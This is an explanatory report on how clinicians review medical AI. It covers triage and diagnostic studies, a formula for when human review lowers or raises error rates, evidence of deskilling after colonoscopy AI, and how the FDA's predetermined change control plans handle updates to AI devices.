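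Errors that researchers planted in the advice may make such a signal look better than it is, because the model didn't produce them and may detect them easily. It may well give a high rating to an error of its own, which it has already assessed as plausible. A hospital considering confidence signals should therefore test them on the model's natural mistakes, and look separately at the cases in which the colour was wrong. The trial also gives physicians either both prompts or neither, so even a clear improvement would not show whether the general reminder contributed anything.

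### What an explanation adds

Explanations seem a natural remedy, since a reviewer who can see the AI's reasoning should be able to find its flaws. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, a study led from Columbia University with 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians. Each participant looked at 12 photographs of skin. Some saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence, while others also saw a heat map, similar images or a plain-language explanation from a large language model.

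Members of the public had to distinguish harmless moles from melanoma, a skin cancer. The plain-language explanation raised their accuracy by 13.4 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1 points when the AI was wrong. With the bare prediction, the changes were 8.6 and 14.6 points. The AI was right on 10 of the 12 images, so the explanation looked better overall:

(10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) / 12 ≈ 7.7 points, compared with about 4.7 for the bare prediction

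The explanation made people follow the AI more, which helps only while the AI is usually right. If people respond the same way to a less accurate AI, the advantage disappears once its accuracy falls below about 58%.

Physicians had the harder task of naming the disease. They gained most from the prediction alone and least from the plain-language explanation, although that difference could be due to chance. Explanations did make their confidence track their accuracy more closely. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with a plain-language explanation and 0.08 without AI. This could help physicians decide when to ask a specialist, even if they diagnose no better.

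Xu and colleagues also found that wrong predictions hardly affected the physicians' accuracy, which they attribute to expertise. Another possible explanation is that the physicians had very little accuracy to lose, since their first choice was correct only 11.5% of the time without AI. The radiologists in the mammogram study did much better when the suggestions were right, and wrong suggestions strongly affected them. The dermatology results are therefore weak evidence that physicians can resist bad advice.

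### Who answers first

Triage software usually shows its recommendation before the nurse records a decision. Xu and colleagues tested whether this order matters by assigning some participants to diagnose each image before seeing the AI's answer and others to see the answer from the start. The second group later reconsidered each image with the answer hidden.

Accuracy in the final round was about the same whether or not the AI went first. But the researchers also counted how many participants were deferential, meaning that they got every image wrong that the AI got wrong. In most conditions, the share of deferential participants was higher when the AI went first. The largest increase among physicians was 19 percentage points, with plain-language explanations. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the version that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026,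 Xu says the order effect was visible even among physicians.

The measure can count physicians as deferential even if they ignored the AI, because each saw only two or three wrong predictions. A physician who ignores the AI and is right 11.5% of the time would have roughly a three-in-four chance of getting all of those cases wrong. Random assignment should spread such physicians evenly, so the difference between the two orders is more informative than the rate in either. But with 153 physicians divided among eight conditions, a 19-point increase amounts to about four people.

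A trial with 70 US physicians found no sign that they scored higher overall when they answered before seeing the AI's answer. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 that compared its own reasoning with the physician's. Physicians averaged 85% when the AI answered first and 82% when they answered first, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups did better than physicians using conventional resources, who scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher than the group that answered first.

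These results are compatible with the Columbia findings. Everett and colleagues did not plant errors, and their AI scored close to 90% on its own, so physicians who deferred to it usually gained. Order seems to change how closely people follow the AI, and whether this helps depends on how often the AI is right. A higher average score may be the wrong goal for a reviewer whose job is to catch the AI's errors, because a nurse who copies a good triage tool will have good average accuracy without catching any of its errors.

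Asking the human first can also bias the AI's answer. In the group where physicians went first, they pasted their own diagnoses into the chat along with the case. The AI's list was meant to be independent, but it included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. If the physician was wrong, the AI was more likely to repeat the mistake.

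Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested how a clinician's reasoning affects AI models' suggestions in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using 61 published cases and 21 versions of eight models. When the prompt included a clinician's reasoning that lacked the correct diagnosis, the models left that diagnosis out of their own lists more often, by 5.4 percentage points on average. The increase was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, the model in the first Lahore trial, and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the clinician's suggestions that expert raters thought could lead to a patient's death.

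Newer models were mostly less influenced by the clinician's answer, but a simpler protection is to keep that answer out of the prompt until the model has given its own. If the clinician also answers before seeing the model's output, any disagreement comes from two independent assessments of the case. This takes longer because the clinician can't start from a draft. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered first spent an average of 57 seconds more per case, or 92 seconds more after the researchers excluded those who had not followed the instructions. The 57-second difference could be due to chance, but an extra minute would take up between a fifth and a third of the time a triage nurse has for a patient.

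## When review makes the final decision better or worse

A nurse who takes an extra minute to judge a case independently will sometimes overrule a correct recommendation. Review corrects some of the system's errors but adds some of the reviewer's own, so it can leave patients better or worse off.

### Errors removed and errors added

Let *e* be the share of a system's outputs that are wrong, *d* the reviewer's catch rate and *f* the false override rate. The reviewer misses a share 1 − *d* of the system's errors and spoils a share *f* of the outputs that were right, so:

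final error rate = *e* × (1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Without review, the error rate is just *e*. Review therefore lowers it only if the errors it removes outnumber the errors it adds:

*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

This assumes that a reviewer who catches an error also corrects it. That is always true when there are only two options, but with five triage levels, a nurse may correctly reject level 4 and then choose level 3 for a patient who needed level 2.

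Suppose a reviewer catches half of a system's errors and wrongly changes 5% of its correct outputs. The table shows what happens in 1,000 cases with a weaker system and a better one.

| In 1,000 cases | System wrong 10% of the time | System wrong 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without review | 100 | 20 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 50 | 10 |
| Correct outputs the reviewer spoils | 45 | 49 |
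| Errors after review | 95 (9.5%) | 59 (5.9%) |

The reviewer is equally good in both columns, but helps slightly in the first and nearly triples the errors in the second. The break-even point is *e* = *f* / (*d* + *f*), which is 0.05/0.55, or about 9.1%.

Review breaks even when half of the reviewer's overrides are right, and adds more errors than it removes when fewer than half are. A hospital can use the share of overrides that were right to check whether review is reducing errors, though that share is a poor guide to how carefully people read alerts.

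The more accurate a system is, the more selective its reviewer must be for review to help. *d* must be more than 9 times *f* when the system is wrong 10% of the time, 49 times when it is wrong 2% of the time, and 199 times when it is wrong 0.5% of the time. If a reviewer catches half the errors of a system that is wrong 2% of the time, review helps only if the reviewer spoils less than about 1% of the system's correct outputs. If a hospital buys more accurate software and leaves its review unchanged, review that used to improve decisions could start to make them worse.

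### When some errors are much worse

Counting errors gives a brain bleed that waits four hours the same weight as a sprained ankle that waits twenty minutes longer. Suppose the 2% system grades 10,000 patients and makes 200 errors. Ten are grave, such as sending the woman with the headache to the low-acuity stream when she has a hemorrhage, and 190 are minor. The same reviewer corrects 5 grave errors and 95 minor ones, but also changes 490 correct grades to incorrect ones. If all 490 new errors are minor, review results in 5 fewer grave errors and 395 more minor ones.

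Review is worthwhile if a grave error is more than 79 times as bad as a minor one. That is easy to believe when a grave error may be fatal and a minor one means a longer wait. At a minute per patient, review also takes about 167 hours of nursing time, or 33 hours for each grave error prevented.

To include all this, let *H* be the average harm from an error that the reviewer corrects, *h* the average harm from one that the reviewer adds, and *k* the cost of reviewing one case, all in the same units. Review is worth its cost if:

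*e* × *d* × *H* > (1 − *e*) × *f* × *h* + *k*

The result depends heavily on what the false overrides are. If only 5 of the 490 (about 1%) moved a patient with a bleed from level 2 to level 3, they would cancel the whole benefit. Reviewers may also catch grave errors at a different rate from errors overall. Some grave errors are obvious, while others are grave because the patient looks well. A hospital that justifies review by the rare disasters it prevents should measure how often reviewers catch the errors that would lead to them, since a good overall catch rate may consist mostly of trivial corrections.

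### Nurses and a model at Mount Sinai

*Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether nurses' judgement added anything to a model's predictions at six emergency departments in New York's Mount Sinai system. At the end of triage, 574 nurses predicted, yes or no, whether each patient would be admitted to hospital. The model, trained on earlier visits, made predictions for the same 46,912 visits.

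Nurses correctly predicted whether a patient would be admitted 81.6% of the time. Only 19.4% of the patients were admitted, so predicting that everyone would go home would have been right 80.6% of the time. However, nurses identified 64.8% of the admitted patients, while that rule would have found none.

At a cutoff of 30% probability, the model had an accuracy of 85.4% and found 70.8% of admissions, both higher than the nurses' figures. It found about 540 more admissions than the nurses did, with about 1,200 fewer false alarms. Raising the cutoff to 50% increased its accuracy to 86.7% but reduced the share of admissions it found to 45.3%.

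The researchers then combined the model's prediction at the 50% cutoff with the nurse's in a vote. The combination was right 86.2% of the time, half a percentage point less than the model alone. Across all the visits, that difference is about 230 predictions, so the nurses' votes changed more predictions from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

This is weaker evidence against human review than it first appears, because the nurses never saw the model's predictions and so could not examine a doubtful one and decide whether to change it. The formula that counted their votes gave a confident prediction the same weight as a guess. Nover and colleagues cite an earlier study by Cameron and colleagues in which nurses predicted admissions less well than a simple score overall, but better when they felt sure. Cameron and colleagues suggested letting nurses overrule the score only in those cases.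 The Mount Sinai nurses did not record how confident they were, so the researchers could not test that suggestion.

The model also used the nurses' own assessments. Its inputs included the text of the triage notes and the acuity level the nurse had assigned, which was one of its three strongest single predictors, along with age and medical history. A nurse who thought a patient looked ill had probably already conveyed this through the acuity level and the notes. The study therefore shows that one extra yes or no from the nurse added nothing to what the nurse had already recorded. It doesn't show how well the model would predict if nobody had assessed the patient.

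### Why the stronger partner matters

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) suggests when to expect such a result. It pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each tested people alone, AI alone and the two together.

The differences below are in Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by how much scores vary from person to person. This allows comparison between studies that used different measures. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

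The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so most of this evidence is about something close to review.

In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, the AI was right 73% of the time both at detecting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds.

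| | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In both tasks *e* is 27%, so the difference comes from *d* and *f*. With birds, people lowered the error rate by 17 percentage points, so they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes (0.17/0.27), and more if they spoiled any correct answers. With hotel reviews, people raised the error rate by 4 points. If they corrected half of the AI's mistakes, they must also have spoiled about 24% of its correct answers.

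Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Under the formula, reviewers who always substitute their own answer have their own error rate, so they make decisions worse if they are less accurate than the system. Less accurate reviewers can improve on the system only by accepting its answer when they are unsure and overriding it when they have a good reason.

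These experiments used AI systems that are at least three years old, and many of the participants were paid online workers or students. The results also varied widely between studies, so the averages don't predict what will happen in a particular hospital. Later medical evidence is mixed. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians did better with GPT-4 than without it, but not as well as the model alone. In the TriageGO study, the nurses who often agreed with the tool were more accurate than it was.

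As AI improves, it will outperform clinicians on more tasks. To justify having clinicians review the AI's decisions on those tasks, a hospital needs to compare the clinicians' final decisions with what the AI would have decided alone, as well as with what clinicians decide without AI.

### When the reviewer is weaker than the system

Triage is already such a task in some settings. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* (Aygun, Imdat and Dalgic, 2026) compared the triage grades that nurses and two chatbots gave 1,505 children at an Istanbul hospital in spring 2025. Paediatric specialists graded each child without seeing the nurse's grade, and the researchers treated the specialists' grades as correct. Nurses gave the same grade as the specialists in 53.1% of cases, ChatGPT-4o in 76.1% and Grok 3 in 47.0%. Of the 129 children whom the specialists considered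 critical, nurses recognised 48, ChatGPT 107 and Grok 126, but Grok gave more than a third of all the children a grade that was too urgent.

If nurses had replaced ChatGPT's grades with their own, accuracy would have fallen by 23 percentage points. But ChatGPT missed 22 critical children, and a nurse who recognises 37% of critical children might have caught about 8 of them if nurses' misses were unrelated to ChatGPT's. So a reviewer who is much less accurate overall can still help by catching some of the most serious errors, provided they don't change too many correct grades.

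The nurses recognised 59.5% of critical children who had a chronic illness, but only 28.3% of those without one. This suggests they would be more useful as reviewers for some patients than for others, although even the higher figure is below ChatGPT's overall rate of 82.9%. The specialists' grades are an imperfect standard, because the researchers did not check how often two specialists would agree about the same child.

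A comparison with physicians shows an even larger gap. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents an October 2026 *Science* study of a system called MAI-DxO. The system and generalist physicians diagnosed simulated cases step by step by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

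If physicians overruled MAI-DxO whenever they would have chosen another diagnosis, the error rate on the hard cases would rise from 17% to 64%. For review to help, the share of the system's errors that physicians correct must be at least 4.9 times the share of its correct diagnoses that they wrongly overrule. For example, a physician who corrected 30% of the system's errors could wrongly overrule at most about 6% of its correct diagnoses without making the final decisions worse.

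Such a physician could exist, because checking a diagnosis can be easier than producing one. Someone who would never have thought of a rare disease may still notice that it doesn't fit the patient's age or a test result. The study measured how well physicians diagnosed alone, so we can't learn their catch rate or false override rate from it.

### What a written case leaves out

Simulated cases may also underrate clinicians. *AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) makes this objection to an earlier version of the Microsoft research, in which MAI-DxO scored 85.5% and 21 physicians scored 20%. It argues that the test removed much of the complexity of real practice, for example by not letting physicians consult textbooks or colleagues, and that 21 generalists were too few to support broad conclusions.

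In the published study, physicians who had reference materials scored 36%, which partly addresses this objection. They were still well behind, although a hospital would normally bring in specialists for such difficult cases.

Clinicians tested on simulated patients can't use what they would notice at the bedside, even if they have access to books. A simulated patient can reveal only what is in the case file, and the file's author has already decided which observations matter. A nurse might see the woman with the headache wince as she bends her neck to sign a form. If nobody records this, the software can't use it, so the nurse could catch an error that the software would miss however well it reasons. This is a good argument for a reviewer who examines the patient, but not for one who sees only the text that the system has already read.

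Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports on a study by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. An OpenAI reasoning model diagnosed real emergency patients at three points between triage and admission, and it matched and often outperformed doctors. The cases had not been edited for teaching, so the result weakens the claim that AI does well only on polished puzzles. But the hospital had already treated these patients, and their records contained observations that staff had made in person.

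Neither study shows whether patients would recover more often if physicians deferred to the AI. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the Microsoft simulation did not establish patient outcomes, and that the company plans a hospital study. That study would be more useful if it recorded the AI's first answer, the physician's final answer and the eventual diagnosis for every patient, which are enough to calculate *e*, *d* and *f*.

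### How reviewers can lose practice

A reviewer's catch rate may fall after the first month. Fatigue and deference can lower it, and so can lack of practice, since a reviewer who relies on software to find problems spends less time finding them unaided.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a physician examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. The centres were in a trial that switched the software on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

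Physicians found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the change and in 22.4% of 648 patients after it, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 physicians had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average.

The study is observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Busier physicians may examine the bowel more quickly and miss more, but the researchers had no data on how long the examinations took. The patients in the two periods also differed somewhat. The fall remained after adjustment for age and sex, but the patients may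 have differed in ways nobody recorded.

The examinations with AI in the second period add to the doubt. Physicians found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, a smaller share than they had found without AI a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues point out that randomised trials have generally found large gains from such software, about 8 percentage points on average. The physicians' own detection may have become worse, with the software only partly making up for it. Alternatively, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or a heavier workload may have affected every examination. The study can't rule out these alternatives because it had no comparison group of similar centres without AI.

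Some of the fall may also be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The centre with the highest initial detection rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, 12.1 percentage points. The detection rate for advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was about 6 per 100 examinations in both periods, though these were too rare for the study to detect a modest change.

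Even if AI caused the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it, because a change in habits seems more plausible than a loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced physicians were unlikely to change much in skill over a few months for unrelated reasons. By the same argument, it would be surprising if they forgot how to find adenomas after about three months with AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that physicians became less focused without the software's help, and they cite an experiment in which physicians' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on. A physician used to waiting for a box on the screen may search less actively when the software is off. Habits may be easier to restore than lost skill, but patients' adenomas are missed in both cases.

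In a letter with the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. Physicians who no longer have to search every frame may pay more attention to exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They compare this to using calculators, and argue that it becomes unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the skills people need when automation is absent or misleading. This exception is important for reviewers because their job is to notice when automation is misleading.

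Other evidence is more reassuring. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues, interprets the results as a sign that physicians can learn from the software over time. In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues, Budzyń and colleagues call their study hypothesis-generating and ask for rigorous trials to establish whether the effect is real. Their original paper suggests randomised crossover trials, in which the same physicians would work with and without a period of exposure to AI, in random order.

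If the effect is real, a modest decline could make review harmful. Detection in the Polish study fell by about a fifth. Suppose the reviewer in the first example declines by the same proportion, from catching 50% of the system's errors to about 39%, while the false override rate stays at 5%. If the system is still wrong 10% of the time, the final error rate rises from 9.5% to about 10.6%, and the hospital would do better without the review.

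A more accurate system could make this worse, because it gives reviewers fewer errors to practise on and, as the formula shows, requires them to be more selective. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals detect a decline early by tracking clinicians' performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular practice with the AI switched off.

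## How the FDA handles algorithms that change after authorization

Like clinicians' own skills, the software they review can change over time. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell software that counts as a medical device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards. If a company tests a triage algorithm on 10,000 patients and the FDA authorizes it, the test results apply to that version and to similar patients.

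A locked algorithm gives the same output for the same input until its maker releases a new version, but it can still become less accurate as patients and hospitals change. One cause is covariate shift, a change in the algorithm's inputs. For example, if a nursing home opens nearby, the emergency department might start seeing many more patients in their eighties, who were rare in the training data. Another cause is concept drift, a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome. If the hospital opens a unit where patients with chest pain can stay for observation without being admitted, the same symptoms would lead to admission less often, and a tool like TriageGO would overestimate the probability of admission.

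An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour in use as it learns from new data. Without human intervention, it might adjust to the older patients or the new unit, but it could also get worse. Suppose an adaptive tool flags patients who are likely to need intensive care, and staff treat them so promptly that many recover on an ordinary ward. The hospital's records then show that many flagged patients never needed intensive care. After learning from those records, the tool might give similar patients lower scores and stop flagging them.

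Reports of harm are a poor way to detect an algorithm's gradual loss of accuracy. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) point out in *AEGIS* that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture this decline because it is not a reportable event. If an algorithm's sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%, each additional missed patient looks like an ordinary miss.

Software can check for covariate shift directly. Afdideh and colleagues used data from two hospitals to test a score that measures how much a new batch of patients differs from earlier ones. At a threshold set in advance, it detected every batch of 500 patients from the second hospital and raised no false alarms about batches from the first. But a hospital's patients probably differ less from month to month than they do from another hospital's patients, so real drift may be harder to detect. The score also can't detect concept drift,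 so it might reveal the arrival of the nursing home's residents but not the effect of the observation unit.

### From a discussion paper to final guidance

A company that wants to make a significant change to an authorized device generally has to apply to the FDA again. This requirement suits a hip implant better than software that the company could improve every few months. In April 2019, the FDA proposed an alternative in a discussion paper, the predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The company describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them, and the FDA reviews this plan together with the device. If the FDA authorizes both, the company can make those changes without a new application.

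The FDA took the idea further in an action plan in January 2021. In December 2022, Congress gave change plans an explicit legal basis by adding section 515C to the main US law on drugs and devices. The FDA published draft guidance in 2023 and the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in December 2024. Baumhardt (2025) notes in *Small Change* that the final version hardly altered the draft's list of required parts but widened the scope from machine learning to AI in general.

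The FDA reissued the guidance under the same title in August 2025, again with a three-part plan. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the guidance covers all three main routes to the US market, including the one for devices similar to a product already on sale, which most AI devices use. The guidance is not binding, so a company can take another approach that satisfies the law.

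Few companies have used these plans so far. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Plans may become more common. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* reports that the FDA recently refused to exempt software that helps radiologists detect disease from premarket review and treats change plans as the preferred way to manage updates.

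There is no clear sign that any continuously learning device is on the US market. In December 2024, Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, described the AI devices then on sale as locked, and in October 2026 Afdideh and colleagues wrote that marketed devices were still "generally locked". By September 2026, the FDA's list of authorized AI devices had grown to 1,614, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). None of them uses generative AI, on which the FDA (2026) asked for public comments in August.

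### What goes into a plan

A plan begins with a description of modifications, which lists the changes the company intends to make. The FDA recommends limiting the list to a few specific changes that the company can test. For example, "retrain on new patients from the same population to raise sensitivity to at least 80%" might be specific enough, but "improve the algorithm" would be too vague. Other changes could include accepting data from a new brand of sensor, adding an input such as age, and improving performance for a group of patients who were scarce in the original data. The company also states how often it expects to update the device, whether software or people will carry out each update, and whether every customer will get the same version.

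The modification protocol sets out how the company will make and test each change. The first of its four parts covers where new data will come from, whether the patients resemble those the device is meant for, and how the company will keep test data away from the developers. Developers who could see the test cases might, even unintentionally, build a model that does well on those cases and worse on new patients.

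The protocol then describes retraining, including which parts of the model may change and what triggers it, such as a certain amount of new data or evidence of drift.

The company sets the pass marks for performance tests in advance. It should compare each new version with both the previous version and the one the FDA originally authorized. If each version were compared only with the last and could be 2 percentage points less sensitive, five updates could all pass and together lower sensitivity by 10 points. If a new version fails, the company should record the failure and not release the change, unless it can trace the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan.

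The last part of the protocol covers how the update will reach hospitals, what the company will tell users, and how it will monitor safety and performance afterwards. The FDA also suggests that companies consider whether they need criteria for returning devices to an earlier version.

The plan ends with an impact assessment of the benefits and risks of the planned changes. The company considers each change separately and then all of them together, because changes that are harmless individually may interact. For example, a company might make a triage tool more sensitive in one update and extend it to children in another. Each update could pass its own tests, but together they might produce more alerts than a children's ward can handle.

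*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update to Fibresolve made under such a plan. Fibresolve analyses chest CT scans to help physicians diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The first version used only the scan, while the second also uses the patient's age, sex and result on a breathing test. On the same 300 patients, sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%, but these differences could be due to chance.

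The plan required statistical evidence that the new version's sensitivity and specificity were each less than 10 percentage points worse than the original's. The new version also had to meet the minimums set for the original on both measures. A version that was a few points less sensitive could therefore have passed the comparison. The wide margin is understandable because the test had only 83 patients with the disease, and a narrower margin would need a larger test. But the margin means authorization under a plan doesn't guarantee that each version is at least as good as the last.

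### Changes outside the plan

If a company makes a significant change that is not in the plan, or makes a planned change without following the protocol, it will probably need a new application. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, intensive care software sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its maker has a plan to retrain the model to reduce false alarms while keeping sensitivity within a set margin of the original. If the retrained model passes the planned tests, the maker can release it. But if the maker finds that a retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, and wants to advertise this, it has to apply again because the plan contained no method for testing such predictions.

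Another example shows how closely a company must follow its own protocol. The maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains it for a group of patients named in the plan, but has to judge which answers are correct by a different standard from the planned one. Although the plan included this change, the maker needs a new application because it did not carry out the planned test.

A company also can't use an existing plan to remove the clinician if the plan never covered that change. In a third example, software helps primary care clinicians assess skin lesions, and its maker wants to offer a version directly to patients. The FDA says this would create new risks and require a new application, even though the software would analyse lesions as it does now.

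The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates, in which software changes the model without a person approving each change. It calls this an evolving area with additional complexity and suggests that companies set boundaries on what the updates can do. For instance, a triage tool might adjust its threshold automatically between two fixed values but need human approval to go beyond them.

Plans can also allow site-specific updates, so hospitals may use different versions of the same product. The company must explain which local conditions justify the differences, and the labeling should reflect each site's version. Local versions may be more accurate at each hospital, but they could mislead clinicians who move between hospitals. With the revised Epic sepsis model, for example, a score of 25 is well below the threshold that Emory needed but well above Michigan's, so a nurse who learned to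 ignore that score at Emory would be wrong to ignore it at Michigan.

### A lower threshold, shift by shift

Suppose an emergency department sees 100 patients per shift, two of whom are critically ill, and uses a triage algorithm to flag patients who may need critical care. Under a plan the FDA has authorized, the maker may retrain the model and lower its threshold to raise sensitivity, as long as specificity stays above 85%.

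The effect on accuracy in this example comes from a sepsis model that Afdideh and colleagues retrained with data from a second hospital, to test software for managing updates. Its sensitivity rose from 75.3% to 80.9%, and its specificity fell from 92.9% to 88.1%. If the triage algorithm changed by the same amounts, the department would see these results over 100 shifts:

| In 100 shifts, with 200 critically ill patients | Before the update | After the update |
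|---|---|---|
| Critically ill patients flagged | 151 | 162 |
| Critically ill patients missed | 49 | 38 |
| False alarms | 696 | 1,166 |
| Flags per shift, true and false | 8.5 | 13.3 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 17.8% | 12.2% |

The update passes, and it finds 11 more critically ill patients. It also causes 470 more false alarms, over 40 for each additional patient found. The 4.8-point fall in specificity raises false alarms by about two thirds, because the share of healthier patients who are flagged goes from 7.1% to 11.9%. If specificity had dropped to the permitted 85%, false alarms would have more than doubled.

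A plan that tested only the AUC would have missed the change in the retrained sepsis model. The model flagged more patients but ranked patients about as well as before, so its AUC only went from 0.924 to 0.922. The FDA asks companies how they will make sure that a gain in one measure, such as sensitivity, doesn't cause an unacceptable loss in another. It is unclear whether the FDA would accept a limit of 85% for this tool. A company could instead set the limit in false alarms per shift, which would be easier for a hospital to judge.

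The law lets the FDA require labeling that users need to operate a device safely as it changes. Under the guidance, the label should state that the device uses machine learning and has a change plan. After an update, it should also describe what changed, summarise the current performance and the data behind it, and explain how users will learn of changes. In this example, the maker would need to report the new sensitivity and specificity. That would satisfy the guidance, but nurses would benefit more from knowing to expect about 13 flags per shift instead of 8 or 9, with about one in eight correct.

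Nurses may also never see the label. Among devices with a published plan for notifying users, Eglovitch reports that 70% used labeling or instructions, 30% used direct contact with users and 18% used release notes. Only 33% used a notice in the software, which a nurse in the middle of a shift would be most likely to see. More than half combined at least two methods. In the guidance, the FDA asks companies to consider how they will show version information when users review the device's output, and whether users can opt out of an update, so a company could answer that it will do neither.

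The increase in false alarms could cancel the benefit of the update. If nurses responded properly to 90% of correct flags before the update, about 136 of the 151 flagged critically ill patients got the right response. With 162 correct flags after the update, nurses would need to respond properly to about 84% of them to reach the same number. If more frequent false alarms push the response rate below that, the flags will help fewer critically ill patients than before, even though the algorithm is more sensitive.

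If the maker had only lowered the threshold, the algorithm would still flag every patient it would have flagged before. Retraining can also change which patients the algorithm misses, and nurses may be unable to notice this from the number of flags.

### What reviewers know about the old version

Clinicians who use a tool for long enough may learn where it fails. A nurse might notice that a triage algorithm underestimates how urgently young patients with severe infections need care, and check its recommendations for them more closely. That knowledge applies to a particular version of the tool. After an update, the nurse may keep checking for errors that have been fixed and miss new ones in other patients.

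*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a doctor whose software predicts which discharged patients will return to hospital. The software is right 95% of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust it for elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its errors on elderly patients.

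Suppose the doctor caught 70% of the old version's errors, because they knew where to expect them, but catches only 20% of the new version's. Before the update, 1.5% of final decisions were wrong because the doctor missed an error (5% × 0.3). After it, 1.6% are (2% × 0.8). Slightly more errors reach patients even though the software makes 60% fewer. If the doctor also keeps overruling the new version where the old one used to fail, even more final decisions will be wrong.

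The catch rates in that calculation are invented, but Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with a game in which paid online workers decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI named Marvin. The correct answers were random, so the workers couldn't learn to judge the objects themselves. But they could learn when Marvin was wrong, because its errors followed a pattern, such as failing on every blue square. For each object, they could accept Marvin's answer or work out the correct one and earn nothing.

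Halfway through 150 objects, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some players, the update only removed errors, so Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares. For others, it also introduced errors on objects Marvin had previously got right. Until they learned the new pattern, players in the second group scored lower than players whose AI never improved. Players in the first group did better than before.

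The size of the penalties helps explain the result. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. A player who knew exactly when to trust Marvin would average 3.2 cents per object before the update and 3.4 cents after it. Over the remaining 75 objects, the update would earn such a player at most 15 extra cents, less than the 16 cents lost by accepting one new error. If the penalty had been smaller, players might have earned more with the more accurate version despite the confusion. The experiment is relevant to medicine because some medical mistakes do serious harm. For a tool whose errors are minor, an update that introduces a few new ones may well be worthwhile.

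The players also saw the result of each decision immediately, so they could learn the new pattern within the game. A triage nurse often never hears what happened to a patient, and may keep relying on outdated knowledge for much longer.

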